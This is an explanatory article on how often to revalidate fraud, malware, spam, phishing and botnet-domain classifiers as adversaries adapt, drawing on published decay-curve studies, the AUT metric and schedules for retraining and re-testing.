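# How often to re-test fraud, malware, spam and abuse classifiers when opponents adapt

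## What revalidation is and why opponents change the question

A detection classifier is a program that sorts incoming items into bad ones and legitimate ones. Banks use classifiers to find fraudulent card payments, antivirus companies use them to find malware, and email providers and social platforms use them to find spam and abusive posts. Engineers fit the program to past examples whose right answers they know, then release it to judge new ones. After release its accuracy tends to fall, by a lot for some detectors and hardly at all for others. Some of the decline comes from ordinary change, such as new products and new customers. The rest comes from opponents, who are people or groups that gain when the classifier misses them and change their behaviour so that it will. The operator eventually has to test the classifier again, which is called revalidation, and the difficulty is deciding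 when to do it.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

Most detectors compute a score for an item and compare it with a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the naive Bayes spam filter, a simple design that did well in the early years of spam. Each feature of a message, such as a word, has a number: the logarithm of how much more often that feature occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up these numbers, plus a starting value for how common spam is overall, and calls the message spam if the sum exceeds the threshold. The threshold is based on how much harm each of the two possible mistakes does. Losing a real email usually does more harm than seeing a junk one, so spam thresholds can be very strict. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, mentions researchers who required a probability of 0.999 before their filter called a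 message spam.

The usual measures of performance all come from one table of counts. Suppose a fraud classifier processes 10,000 card payments, 50 of them fraudulent, and flags 100.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 60 | 9,890 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of bad items that the classifier catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items wrongly flagged, here 60 of 9,950, or about 0.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is close to useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would get 99.5% of payments right, compared with 99.3% for this one.

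These numbers can change even when the classifier gets no better or worse. If fraud doubled to 100 payments in 10,000 while recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise from 40% to about 57%. The share of bad cases does change this much in practice. Fawcett cites a user whose daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month.

The threshold can also go stale while the scores remain good. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on three months of files and tested separately on each later month, with a threshold meant to produce a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In two of those months the rate was 0.35% and 0.62%. Over the same period, the ROC-AUC, which measures how well the scores rank bad items above legitimate ones regardless of threshold, never dropped below 0.9986. An operator watching only the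 ROC-AUC would have missed that false positives were at six times the intended rate in the worse month.

### Monitoring, revalidation and retraining

Monitoring means continuously tracking a deployed classifier's inputs, scores and known errors. It takes few resources but gives an incomplete picture. The bank in the example knows within the hour how many payments its classifier flagged, but the 10 frauds the classifier missed are among 9,900 payments that nobody checked. Monitoring helps the operator decide whether something looks odd enough to investigate.

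Revalidation goes further than monitoring because it tests the deployed classifier afresh and ends in a decision to keep, adjust, retrain or withdraw it. That decision requires items with trustworthy labels, including some that the classifier let through. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, makes a similar distinction. Under its *Model risk management principles for banks*, firms compare a model's performance with set thresholds on an ongoing basis. They separately carry out a periodic independent revalidation, usually lighter than the first validation, to establish whether the model has worked as intended and whether earlier findings still hold.

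Retraining means fitting the classifier again on newer data. It is one possible result of revalidation, and its purpose is to repair a model that has gone out of date.

Monthly retraining often helps, but it doesn't replace testing, because a retrained model is a new model and its performance is unknown until somebody tests it. In the malware study above, monthly retraining held the false-positive rate between 0.03% and 0.19% in every month but one, when it reached 0.34%. Retraining also cannot repair some failures. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, discuss "data nullification", in which attackers learn so much about legitimate items that they can imitate them perfectly in every feature the classifier measures. Bad and good items then overlap completely, and refitting on the same features cannot separate them. The defender has to find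 new features or redesign the system. In other cases, retraining is unnecessary because moving the threshold is enough.

Most published experiments compare retraining schedules, and very few compare testing schedules. The retraining experiments are only indirect evidence about revalidation, because a retraining schedule can look good even if the experiment didn't test whether the old model needed replacing.

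### Concept drift

The general name for the ageing process is concept drift, a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and correct label, that makes a trained model outdated. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define it through the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, that is, how often each combination of the two occurs. Drift has happened between times t₀ and t₁ if, for some x,

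P_t₀(x, y) ≠ P_t₁(x, y).

Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), a change in P(x, y) must come from a change in P(x), P(y|x), or both. P(x) is the distribution of incoming items, and P(y|x) is how likely each label is for an item that looks like x.

Fawcett's history of spam has an example of each kind of change. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with advertisements for playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". This changed P(x), the mix of incoming mail, but not the right label, since a recipient would have called such an advertisement spam a year earlier too. The "Nigerian money" scam, in which the sender asked for help moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank, changed P(y|x). Before the scam, words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam, but afterwards an email containing both deserved real suspicion.

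The terminology is inconsistent. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), researchers usually call a change in P(x) virtual drift and a change in P(y|x) real drift, but some call the first data drift and use "concept drift" only for the second. The definition of concept drift from Gama and colleagues covers both kinds of change.

When to re-test depends partly on which changes an operator can see. A change in P(x) shows up in the inputs alone, but a change in P(y|x) can leave the inputs looking the same, so that only labels reveal it. Ev​en a visible change does not always hurt performance. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a public set of 590,000 payment transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had clearly shifted between the earlier and later halves, yet the loss of performance was absent or inconsistent. Re-testing at every shift in those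 inputs would have been mostly wasted effort.

### Drift that depends on the classifier

Adversarial drift is change in the data that opponents cause by responding to the classifier, whereas ordinary drift would happen even if the classifier didn't exist. Dalvi and colleagues made this point in 2004 against the drift-handling methods of the time, which allowed for changes over time but not for changes that depended on the classifier.

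Dalvi and colleagues modelled the dependence as a game. Suppose a spam message scores 5 and the threshold is 3, so the spammer has to lower the score by a little over 2 points. Misspelling a telltale word removes 1.5 and adding harmless words removes another 0.7, but each edit has a cost because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer finds the cheapest set of edits that gets the message under the threshold and makes them if getting through is worth more than they cost. Otherwise, the spammer leaves the message alone. In the model, the spammer knows the filter completely. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, where opponents more often learn by sending variants and noting which ones get through.

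Sethi and Kantardzic list three ways the resulting drift differs from ordinary drift: only the malicious items change, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. Ordinary drift can be harmless, as it seems to have been in Dasari's payment data, whereas an opponent keeps only the changes that work. Because the drift depends on the classifier, repairing the classifier also changes how opponents attack next. For example, spammers who broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation moved on to other tricks once filters could detect this one. The past pace of ordinary drift gives an operator some idea of its future pace, but the past is a poorer guide with an opponent because the pace partly depends on the defender's own last move.

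Opponents also influence the timing of change. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, argues that a defence which waits to measure drift before reacting will always lag behind an adversary who chooses when to change. This seems right, but the argument does not establish how long the lag is, and a lag of two months poses a different problem from one of two hours.

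Fraudsters can also change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. An alarm that monitors only inputs will then not go off. In the table of payments, if all 50 frauds came to resemble everyday purchases, the mix of inputs would shift by at most half a per cent, which a busy weekend could easily mask, while recall could drop from 80% to almost nothing.

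A classifier's performance can also decline for reasons unrelated to an opponent. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) repeats an older division of malware change into three sources: malware writers fix bugs and add functions, their compilers and libraries get updates, and they disguise their code to escape detection. Only the disguise is a response to detectors. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a fraud system in live use at an online retailer, likewise separates fraudsters' adaptation from changes in business rules, such as the number of investigations the company can afford next month. An operator who sees recall fall often won't know which kind of change caused it, and has to plan tests for both.

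### Calendar, trigger or both

A calendar schedule sets fixed dates for revalidation, such as every quarter or every January. US bank supervisors long asked for a review of each model at least once a year, in guidance that the FDIC (2024) also published, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. A calendar schedule is easy to budget for and audit. But its dates don't change in response to events, so a team may test a classifier in March, when it is working well, and not in May, when it fails.

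A trigger is a measured signal or an event that starts an unscheduled revalidation, such as a jump in confirmed fraud, a jump in the number of flagged items, or a report of a new attack technique. Triggers direct effort to the times when something seems wrong. Their weakness is that somebody has to choose how sensitive to make them. A trigger that is too sensitive wears out the team with false alarms, and one that isn't sensitive enough fires after most of the damage has happened. A mixed schedule keeps fixed dates in case no trigger fires, and lets triggers bring a test forward.

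*An overview of concept drift applications*, by Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, describes the same two basic strategies for updating models, refitting periodically and refitting on an alarm. Experiments that compare them disagree on which is better. Dasari simulated data streams with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model went live. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, scheduled retraining was more accurate than either kind of alarm after abrupt and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points. Alarms did better only when old patterns kept recurring, and one kind of alarm had used most of its retrainings on noise before the drift began. In the malware experiments in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), however, retraining on alarms achieved accuracy comparable to that of periodic retraining, and Kalný and colleagues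 report that it required training about 40% fewer models.

Neither experiment had an opponent who reacted to the defender, so both results are better evidence about ordinary drift than about opponents. Dasari's simulation also supplied the right answer immediately after every prediction, but fraud teams face a label delay, the time between a classifier's decision and reliable knowledge of the right answer.

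To compare schedules at all, one needs a common unit. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) holds that the best retraining schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. The same reasoning carries over to testing. Call the time between the start of a successful evasion and the defender's response the exposure. Then, over a year,

total cost = (number of tests × cost per test) + (harm per day of evasion × total days of exposure).

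Testing more often raises the first term and should lower the second. Suppose the 10,000 payments are one day's traffic, and a new trick cuts the frauds caught from 40 to 20. The classifier then misses 20 extra frauds a day. With a test every 90 days, a trick that starts at a random time continues for 45 days on average before the next test. That lets through 900 extra frauds, plus any missed while labels arrive and engineers prepare a fix. A trigger that cut the average wait to 10 days would reduce the 900 to 200, and would be worth having if its false alarms cost less than the 700 frauds it prevented.

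In measurable terms, the question is which test timing keeps the harm from undetected failure low at an acceptable testing cost. The calculation above applies when evasion starts at a random moment, but an opponent who has worked out the test dates can start the day after a test and go undetected for the full 90 days.

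## How fast malware and botnet detectors decay

The harm from waiting 90 days to re-test a detector depends on how much its performance can drop in that time. This drop is convenient to measure for malware because public archives hold millions of files, each with the date it appeared. A researcher can, for example, train a detector on files that existed at the end of 2014, then test it on files from the following years.

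### Testing in time order

To imitate deployment, a researcher trains the detector on files from before a cut-off date, freezes it, and scores it separately on each later month. Plotting the monthly scores against the time since the training data ended gives a decay curve.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a fair test. Every training file must be older than every test file. The malware and legitimate files in a test month must come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can score well just by telling old software from new. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android apps at the time.

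Many earlier studies ignored the files' dates and held out a random part of the files for testing, often through cross-validation, which repeats the split until every file has been tested once. But malware comes in families, which are groups of programs built from similar code. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training set, so most of the malware in the test set has close relatives there. In real use, new families keep appearing that the detector has never seen.

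Kan and colleagues measured the difference with Drebin, a well-known Android detector. Without running an app, Drebin lists its features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls, and adds up a weight for each. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 in cross-validation, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the test set also inflates results. Increasing the share from 10% to 90% raised the same detector's score from 0.47 to 0.53, because precision rises with the share of malware. A version trained on 90% malware scored 0.80 on the 90% test set and 0.39 on the realistic 10% set.

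### Area under time

To compare whole curves, Kan and colleagues use the area under time, or AUT, which is the average height of a decay curve. For a performance measure f, such as F1, over N test periods,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

Each term is the average of the scores for two neighbouring periods. Suppose F1 is 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50 over four successive months. The three neighbouring pairs average 0.80, 0.675 and 0.55, and the mean of those averages gives an AUT of 0.675. The first and last months count half as much as the months between them, although in this example the result equals the plain average. A detector that made no mistakes would have an AUT of 1.

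An AUT score means little unless the period it covers is given, because a detector that decays will score better over six months than over four years. The measure has still become popular. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection contest in which one track ranked entries by AUT on apps from 2020 to 2022, with nine legitimate apps for every malicious one.

### Android, Windows and PDF files

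The main experiment in *TESSERACT* used 259,230 Android apps. Drebin trained on the apps of 2014 and then ran without any update on those of 2015 to 2018. Its AUT for F1 over the 48 months was 0.50, against the 0.85 from cross-validation. Broken down by quarter, the curve looks like this:

| Year after training | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
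| 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

Drebin was already ten points below its cross-validation score in the first quarter, when it was newest. It stayed near that level through the third quarter, then fell, and partly recovered after month 28. Nobody had changed the detector, so the recovery must have come from the apps, which had become easier for a 2014 model to classify. A detector's age alone is therefore a rough guide to its performance.

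Most of Drebin's errors over the four years were missed malware. It missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 legitimate ones. Precision stayed stable for the first 24 months, so an operator who checked only the flagged apps would have seen little wrong, even though recall averaged only 0.49 over that period.

A neural network using the same features did no better overall, with an AUT of 0.49. The original *TESSERACT* (2018), which covered a shorter period, had suggested that deep learning aged more slowly. In the longer test, the network led during the second year but lost its lead in the third.

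Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files held up better than Drebin did on Android apps. On Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, a detector trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over its first 24. The PDF detector had an AUT of 0.97 in a test that lasted only ten weeks, while Drebin scored 0.75 in its first quarter. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android does.

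The way the Windows files were selected and labelled complicates the comparison. The people who assembled them deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 portion, where the detector declined. But a Windows file counted as malware only if at least 40 antivirus engines flagged it, against four for an Android app, so the test left out the less obvious malware.

A newer Windows test also found a fairly gentle decline. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional classifier on files from September 2019 and earlier. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Monthly updates raised its average recall over the period from 0.936 to 0.958.

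### What fresh labels buy

Kan and colleagues also tested how much of Drebin's decline an operator could prevent. Each month they labelled some of the newest apps, the ones the detector was least certain about, and retrained it with them included.

| Share of apps labelled each month | Apps labelled in four years | AUT for F1 over 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.496 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.632 |
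| 5% | 10,052 | 0.698 |
| 10% | 20,127 | 0.705 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.763 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.794 |

The first 1,993 labels, about 42 a month, added 0.136 to the AUT, and the remaining 199,000 or so added 0.162. Because labels are expensive, it matters that a small labelling budget achieved nearly half of the total gain. Even an unlimited budget didn't restore the 0.85 seen in cross-validation. Letting the detector set doubtful apps aside without retraining it helped much less, with an AUT of 0.537.

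Choosing to label the apps a detector is least sure about works only if its confidence still reflects how likely it is to be right. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that confidence can become unreliable while accuracy still looks good, in which case analysts end up labelling apps that do little to improve the detector.

Every budget in the table used monthly updates, so these experiments compare amounts of labelling and don't show that a month is the right interval. The data are also old, with the newest Android app dating from December 2018 and the PDF files from 2012.

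### Android malware up to 2025

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers more recent years, with 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. It leaves out 2015 because the archive lacked usable entries for that year. The researchers trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a baseline. One detector, a LightGBM model built from decision trees, had an F1 of 0.975 on the held-back months, 0.595 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.472 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then to 64.1%.

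F1 scores vary widely between years within each group. The standard deviation for 2016 and 2017 was 0.28. With only two years in the group, that implies a score of roughly 0.8 or more in one year and 0.4 or less in the other, which fits the sharp drop Haque and colleagues report between 2016 and 2017. Scores rose again in 2019 to 2022, then fell steeply from 2023 to 2024.

Some of that last fall comes from the make-up of the data. *LAMDA* aimed for equal numbers of malicious and legitimate apps, which is already far from real conditions, but it contains only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025. It has 44,640 legitimate apps for 2025. At the detector's average false-positive rate for the later years, 1.3%, it would wrongly flag about 580 of them, and its F1 for 2025 would be about 0.07 even if it caught all the malware. The 0.472 gives that year the same weight as every other.

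Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, found a similar pattern in 858,859 apps. Detectors trained on 2013 data using static features, meaning those visible without running the app, scored around 0.9 in 2014, around 0.4 in 2016 and 2017, and between 0.28 and 0.36 after that. The two studies share several authors and take their apps from the same archive, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent study would give. *McNdroid* also tested regular updates, which slowed the decline a great deal but didn't stop it. With 400 new labels every month, the better of two updating methods scored 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 from 2018 on.

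Measured decay can depend as much on the dataset as on the detector. Haque and colleagues ran the same methods on API Graph, an older Android dataset, training on data from 2012. LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 in 2014, then levelled off at 0.68 for 2015 to 2018, without the large swings seen in *LAMDA*. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) also reports striking discrepancies between two widely used Android datasets covering the same period. Operators therefore take a considerable risk if they copy a re-test interval from a published curve. Even a short curve from their own traffic is a better basis.

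Detectors that use large language models appear to age more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CL-Malware, a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92% in 2017 to 62% in 2021. A system of language-model agents that examined each app's behavior kept its accuracy between roughly 87% and 92%, though its recall dropped to about 77% in 2021. *MARD* (2026) reports an F1 above 0.84 throughout the same five years for another set of agents. CL-Malware, which *MARD* describes as updating itself with new labels, held an F1 of about 0.90 until 2019 and fell to 0.71 in 2021.

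It is hard to know how much of this advantage is real. The system in *Trident*, which combines a conventional classifier with a language model and rules the language model wrote, kept an F1 of 0.975 for a year on malware from 2019 and 2020. But the language model, Google's Gemini 3, was trained years after that malware circulated. It may have learned from descriptions of the programs in the test, which would violate the condition that training data must be older than test data. The same doubt applies to the agents in *Moirae* and *MARD*. Testing these systems on malware newer than their language models would resolve it.

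### Botnet domains

A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled by one operator. The malware on each computer has to contact the operator, but a fixed web address would be easy to block. Many botnets therefore use a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long list of addresses that both the malware and the operator can calculate. The operator needs to register only a few of them. A detector tries to recognise these addresses from their text alone, which gives malware writers a reason to make them look ordinary.

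For *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected about 149 million distinct generated addresses and 49 million legitimate ones from 2017 to 2025. They trained detectors on the first three years of data and tested them, without retraining, on each of the next six. HMT, a detector from 2023, missed 6.9% of the generated addresses in 2020 and 10.3% in 2025. Their own detector, also called DRIFT, missed 4.0% in 2020 and 6.7% in 2025. This decay is slow compared with the Android results, even though 83 of the 148 botnet families in the collection were absent from the training data. DRIFT missed 14.4% of the addresses from those unseen families.

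False alarms grew faster than misses. HMT wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate addresses in 2020 and 7.2% in 2025, while DRIFT's rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to new naming habits among legitimate sites, which is ordinary drift unrelated to botnets. For a network that looks up millions of addresses a day, wrongly flagging nearly one in ten legitimate addresses could be worse than the extra misses.

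Most of the rise in false alarms came between 2023 and 2024, when HMT's rate went from 2.8% to 6.6%. Some of that increase may reflect changes in the collection rather than changes on the internet. One of the collection's two sources of legitimate addresses had closed in 2022, and the number of legitimate entries it gained per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024. The count of known botnet families also rose from 81 to 148 in 2024.

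Lee and colleagues first trained separate models on single years of data. A model trained on 2023 data began with low error rates but got worse within a year or two, and they conclude that yearly retraining gives "at best, short-lived improvements". In a later experiment, they either retrained from scratch every year on all the data so far or updated the existing model with the newest year's data. Both approaches reduced the decline, and updating generally worked better than retraining from scratch. The two findings are compatible because a retrained model starts to get worse at once, so the operator has to keep retraining it to maintain the benefit.

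### From a decay curve to an interval

Operators can use a decay curve to work out how long they can wait before re-testing, once they have set a minimum acceptable recall. Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and monthly recall is 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.70. Recall first falls below the minimum in month 4, so a fix must be in place by the end of month 3. If the test takes two weeks and the fix another two, the test must start by the end of month 2. The rebound to 0.82 in month 5 doesn't allow a longer wait, because recall would already have been too low in month 4.

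The three acceptable months start when the training data ends, not when the detector is released. If engineers need six weeks to build and approve the detector, half of that time has passed by its release.

The curve is also imprecise when the sample is small. A recall of 0.79 measured on 100 malicious files has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so month 4 in the example might be no worse than month 3. With 1,000 files, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. A single curve also covers only one period. Testing the *LAMDA* detector only up to the end of 2016, for example, would have missed the sharp drop that followed. It is safer to repeat the test from several starting dates and base the re-test interval on the worse curves.

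AUT can hide both long periods of poor performance and sudden drops, so it does not replace the performance curve. Drebin's quarterly F1 was at least 0.60 for the first twelve months and below 0.60 for the entire second year, yet its AUT over those 24 months was 0.61. An operator who required an F1 of at least 0.60 and looked only at AUT could mistakenly choose a two-year re-test interval. Years 3 and 4 both have an AUT of 0.39, but only year 4 ended with a fall in F1 from 0.55 to 0.14 between one quarter and the next. For this reason, Kan and colleagues recommend also calculating AUT over shorter windows.

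A detector's false positive rate may become unacceptable before its recall does. The DRIFT detector would have met a 90% minimum for recall in all six test years, but it would have failed in 2024 if the operator also refused to flag more than 5% of legitimate addresses. Setting a re-test interval therefore requires a limit for each kind of error, and the interval depends on which limit is crossed first.

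### What frozen detectors leave out

All of these curves come from research models, most of which were frozen. A commercial antivirus product receives updates throughout the year and has other defences, such as lists of known malicious files, so its users would rarely see results like Drebin's in its fourth year. The curves are better evidence of what happens when maintenance stops or fails unnoticed than of how a maintained product performs.

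The tests are too easy in one respect. The Android collections include an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as legitimate if none do. They exclude apps flagged by one to three engines, which Kan and colleagues estimate make up about 9% of the archive. A deployed detector has to classify those apps too, and they are probably among the hardest.

The curves also mix ordinary drift with adversarial drift, and nobody has cleanly separated the two. In *McNdroid*, the features of legitimate apps moved further from their 2013 baseline than those of malware did, which suggests that a large part of the drift is ordinary. But in *LAMDA*, the false-positive rate stayed low while misses rose sharply, so changes in legitimate apps did little harm there. The additional misses could come from opponents disguising their code, from new kinds of malware that would have appeared anyway,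 or from both.

Any evasion in these malware collections was aimed at the antivirus products of the day, not at the detectors being tested. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and keep changing the code until nothing detects it. A detector that opponents can test against in this way could fail much sooner than its decay curve suggests.

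## How fast spam, phishing, fraud and abuse filters decay

Spam, phishing, payment fraud and abusive posts are harder to follow over time than malware, because hardly anyone publishes dated collections of the ordinary items a filter has to let through. People don't want strangers reading their email, and banks rarely release customers' transactions. Fawcett complained in 2003 that he knew of no public data containing real fraudulent transactions. Researchers have mostly relied on mail sent to bait addresses, a few volunteers' mailboxes and data combined from different sources. Their results range from almost no loss over ten months to a loss of 30 percentage points over three years, and part of that range comes from how they assembled the data.

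### Spam

Fawcett's main objection was that researchers treated spam filtering as sorting a fixed set of documents. The real task, which he called "in vivo" filtering, is to judge one person's mail as it arrives. To show how much that mail changes, he compared each word's weekly count in a 2002 spam archive with its average for the year. Words like "free" and "click" came and went all year, "christmas" surged near the end, and the vocabulary of the Nigerian money scam surged in a single week. Fawcett concluded that constant, seasonal and short-lived patterns overlap, rather than spam drifting from one form to the next. A test in a quiet week can therefore miss a problem, and old training data can become useful again.

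Spammers also reacted to filters, for instance by hiding formatting code inside telltale words, but Fawcett did not measure how much accuracy any filter lost as a result.

Over the next few years, researchers proposed several ways to keep filters current. *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* (Martins da Cruz and Cormack, 2009) describes two that resemble today's choices. Cunningham and colleagues used a trigger, retraining their filter whenever its accuracy fell below a set level. Delany and colleagues added each misclassified message to the filter's stored examples and periodically retrained it to remove the less relevant ones. But very few people had measured how filters perform without updates, and the limited results from Delany's group seemed specific to their type of filter.

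Martins da Cruz and Cormack used two people's mail to measure how a spam filter's error changes as its training mail ages. One mailbox, mostly in English, held 160,000 messages from about eight months. The other, from a French-speaking country, held about 207,000 from eleven months. They always tested the filter on the latest month and trained it on a single month, which they moved further into the past with each test. They measured error as the share of pairs of one spam and one legitimate message that the filter ranked in the wrong order.

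In the French mailbox, the share of misranked pairs rose from about 0.015% with fresh training mail to 0.025% with mail ten months old. The margin of error ran from 0.005% to 0.05%, so there may have been no real change. In the English mailbox, the share rose tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%, with six-month-old mail, but was 0.1% with seven-month-old mail. Even the worst result, 0.2%, is one misranked pair in 500.

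Updating only the spam in the training data did far more damage. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack combined new spam with older legitimate mail from the English mailbox, the filter rejected legitimate messages in large numbers, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two older than the spam. Every recent message in training was spam, so the filter had learned to treat signs of recency as signs of spam. Removing the message headers fixed this but raised the overall error about tenfold.

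They then trained the same filter to tell new messages from old ones and deleted the features it relied on, including server names, software versions and daylight-saving markers. After that, mixing old and new mail did little harm, and new legitimate mail with old spam worked nearly as well as all-new mail. A re-test built from this month's spam and last year's legitimate mail can have the same problem, because the filter can tell the two apart by age.

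These results cover less than a year, two recipients and one type of filter, but they show that a spam filter from that period could go months without an update and still rank messages well. One likely reason is that headers were more informative than message text. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers kept rewriting their messages but sent them through much the same networks of hijacked computers.

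### Phishing

*AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) tested an email filter on phishing from each year between 2015 and 2025, and separately on ordinary spam from the same years. The filter first scores the links in a message, then sends doubtful cases to a small language model that reads the text. Its F1 was 0.986 on held-out messages from the collections it was trained on, 0.950 on the eleven years of phishing and 0.944 on the spam.

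The yearly F1 score for phishing was highest in 2017, at 0.979, and lowest in 2025, at 0.925. Recall fell from 0.993 to 0.913 between those years, so the share of phishing that got through rose from under 1% to almost 9%. The spam score had no such trend. It was lowest in 2019, at 0.912, and then partly recovered. Berjawi and colleagues link the later decline in phishing detection to messages written with language models and to more convincing web addresses. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

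The test was not strictly in time order. Some of the training links date from 2024 and 2025, and one training collection consists of phishing that language models generated. More seriously, the legitimate mail in every test year came from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and one of the training collections, TREC 2005, also drew on Enron mail. A filter can do well partly by recognising old office mail, a problem that Martins da Cruz and Cormack also had and then removed. The yearly figures are therefore some evidence about missed phishing, but almost none about how often the filter would block a legitimate message written in 2025.

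Other filters have lost more on unfamiliar mail. Berjawi and colleagues cite a combination of ten models whose ROC-AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.761 on a collection from 2024. They also cite a test in which rewording known phishing emails with a language model was enough, without any time passing, to lower the F1 of Gmail's filter from 0.968 to 0.888.

Detectors that judge only the text of a link seem to get much worse with age. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) took about 10,000 links from each of four collections, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table gives the share of phishing links the model caught.

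| Trained on | Same year | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | – | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | – | – | 68.9% |

The first row falls by 30 points in three years and then partly recovers, which steady ageing would not produce. Each year's links came from a different collection, so the differences between years also reflect how people gathered the links. The last column is more informative because all its results use the same test data, links from 2024. Moving the training data from 2016 to 2019 gained 11 points on those links, but moving it from 2019 to 2021 gained less than one.

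Fernando and Komninos added a second check, which compared each link with known phishing and legitimate links and could overrule the random forest. With this check, the 2016 model caught 74% to 75% of phishing links in each of the three later years. But it also wrongly flagged 10% to 20% of legitimate links in 2021 and 2024, which few email users would tolerate.

A shorter test comes from the Ethereum blockchain, where criminals publish small programs, called smart contracts, that trick people into signing away their money. *PhishingHook* (De Rosa, Queyrut and colleagues, 2025) trained three detectors on contracts from October 2023 to January 2024 and tested them on each of the next nine months. The AUT for F1 was 0.89 for a random forest, 0.84 for a language model and 0.79 for a model that treats the code as an image. With a random split of a similar data set, their F1 scores were 0.93,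 0.90 and 0.86. The gaps of 0.04 to 0.07 are small and may partly come from training on fewer months of data.

The best evidence from live service concerns who sends phishing rather than how it is worded. In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with Barracuda Networks, an email security company, to study more than 800,000 phishing emails that had reached employees' accounts. They compared January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021. In at least one of those months, 132 networks counted as heavy phishing sources, meaning that they sent more than 150 phishing emails and that phishing made up at least 2% of their mail. Only 26 of them qualified in two or more months, and nine in all three.

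Individual senders moved on even faster. On one network that was a heavy source in all three months, the average internet address sent phishing over a period of 41.5 hours. On another, the busiest addresses sent all their phishing within half an hour. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which cloud addresses stayed on blocklists for 20 to 30 days, and many of these senders would have stopped long before then. Martins da Cruz and Cormack's idea that sending routes change slowly did not hold for these attackers.

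Barracuda then deployed a new detector that counted the phishing and legitimate emails from each address over recent days and calculated a risk score. Luo and colleagues tried windows of up to 90 days and found that a daily window best balanced catching phishing with avoiding false alarms. Over nearly five months, the detector flagged 3% to 5% more phishing per day than the company's existing classifiers. Analysts who checked its output one day a week during the first month found no false positives.

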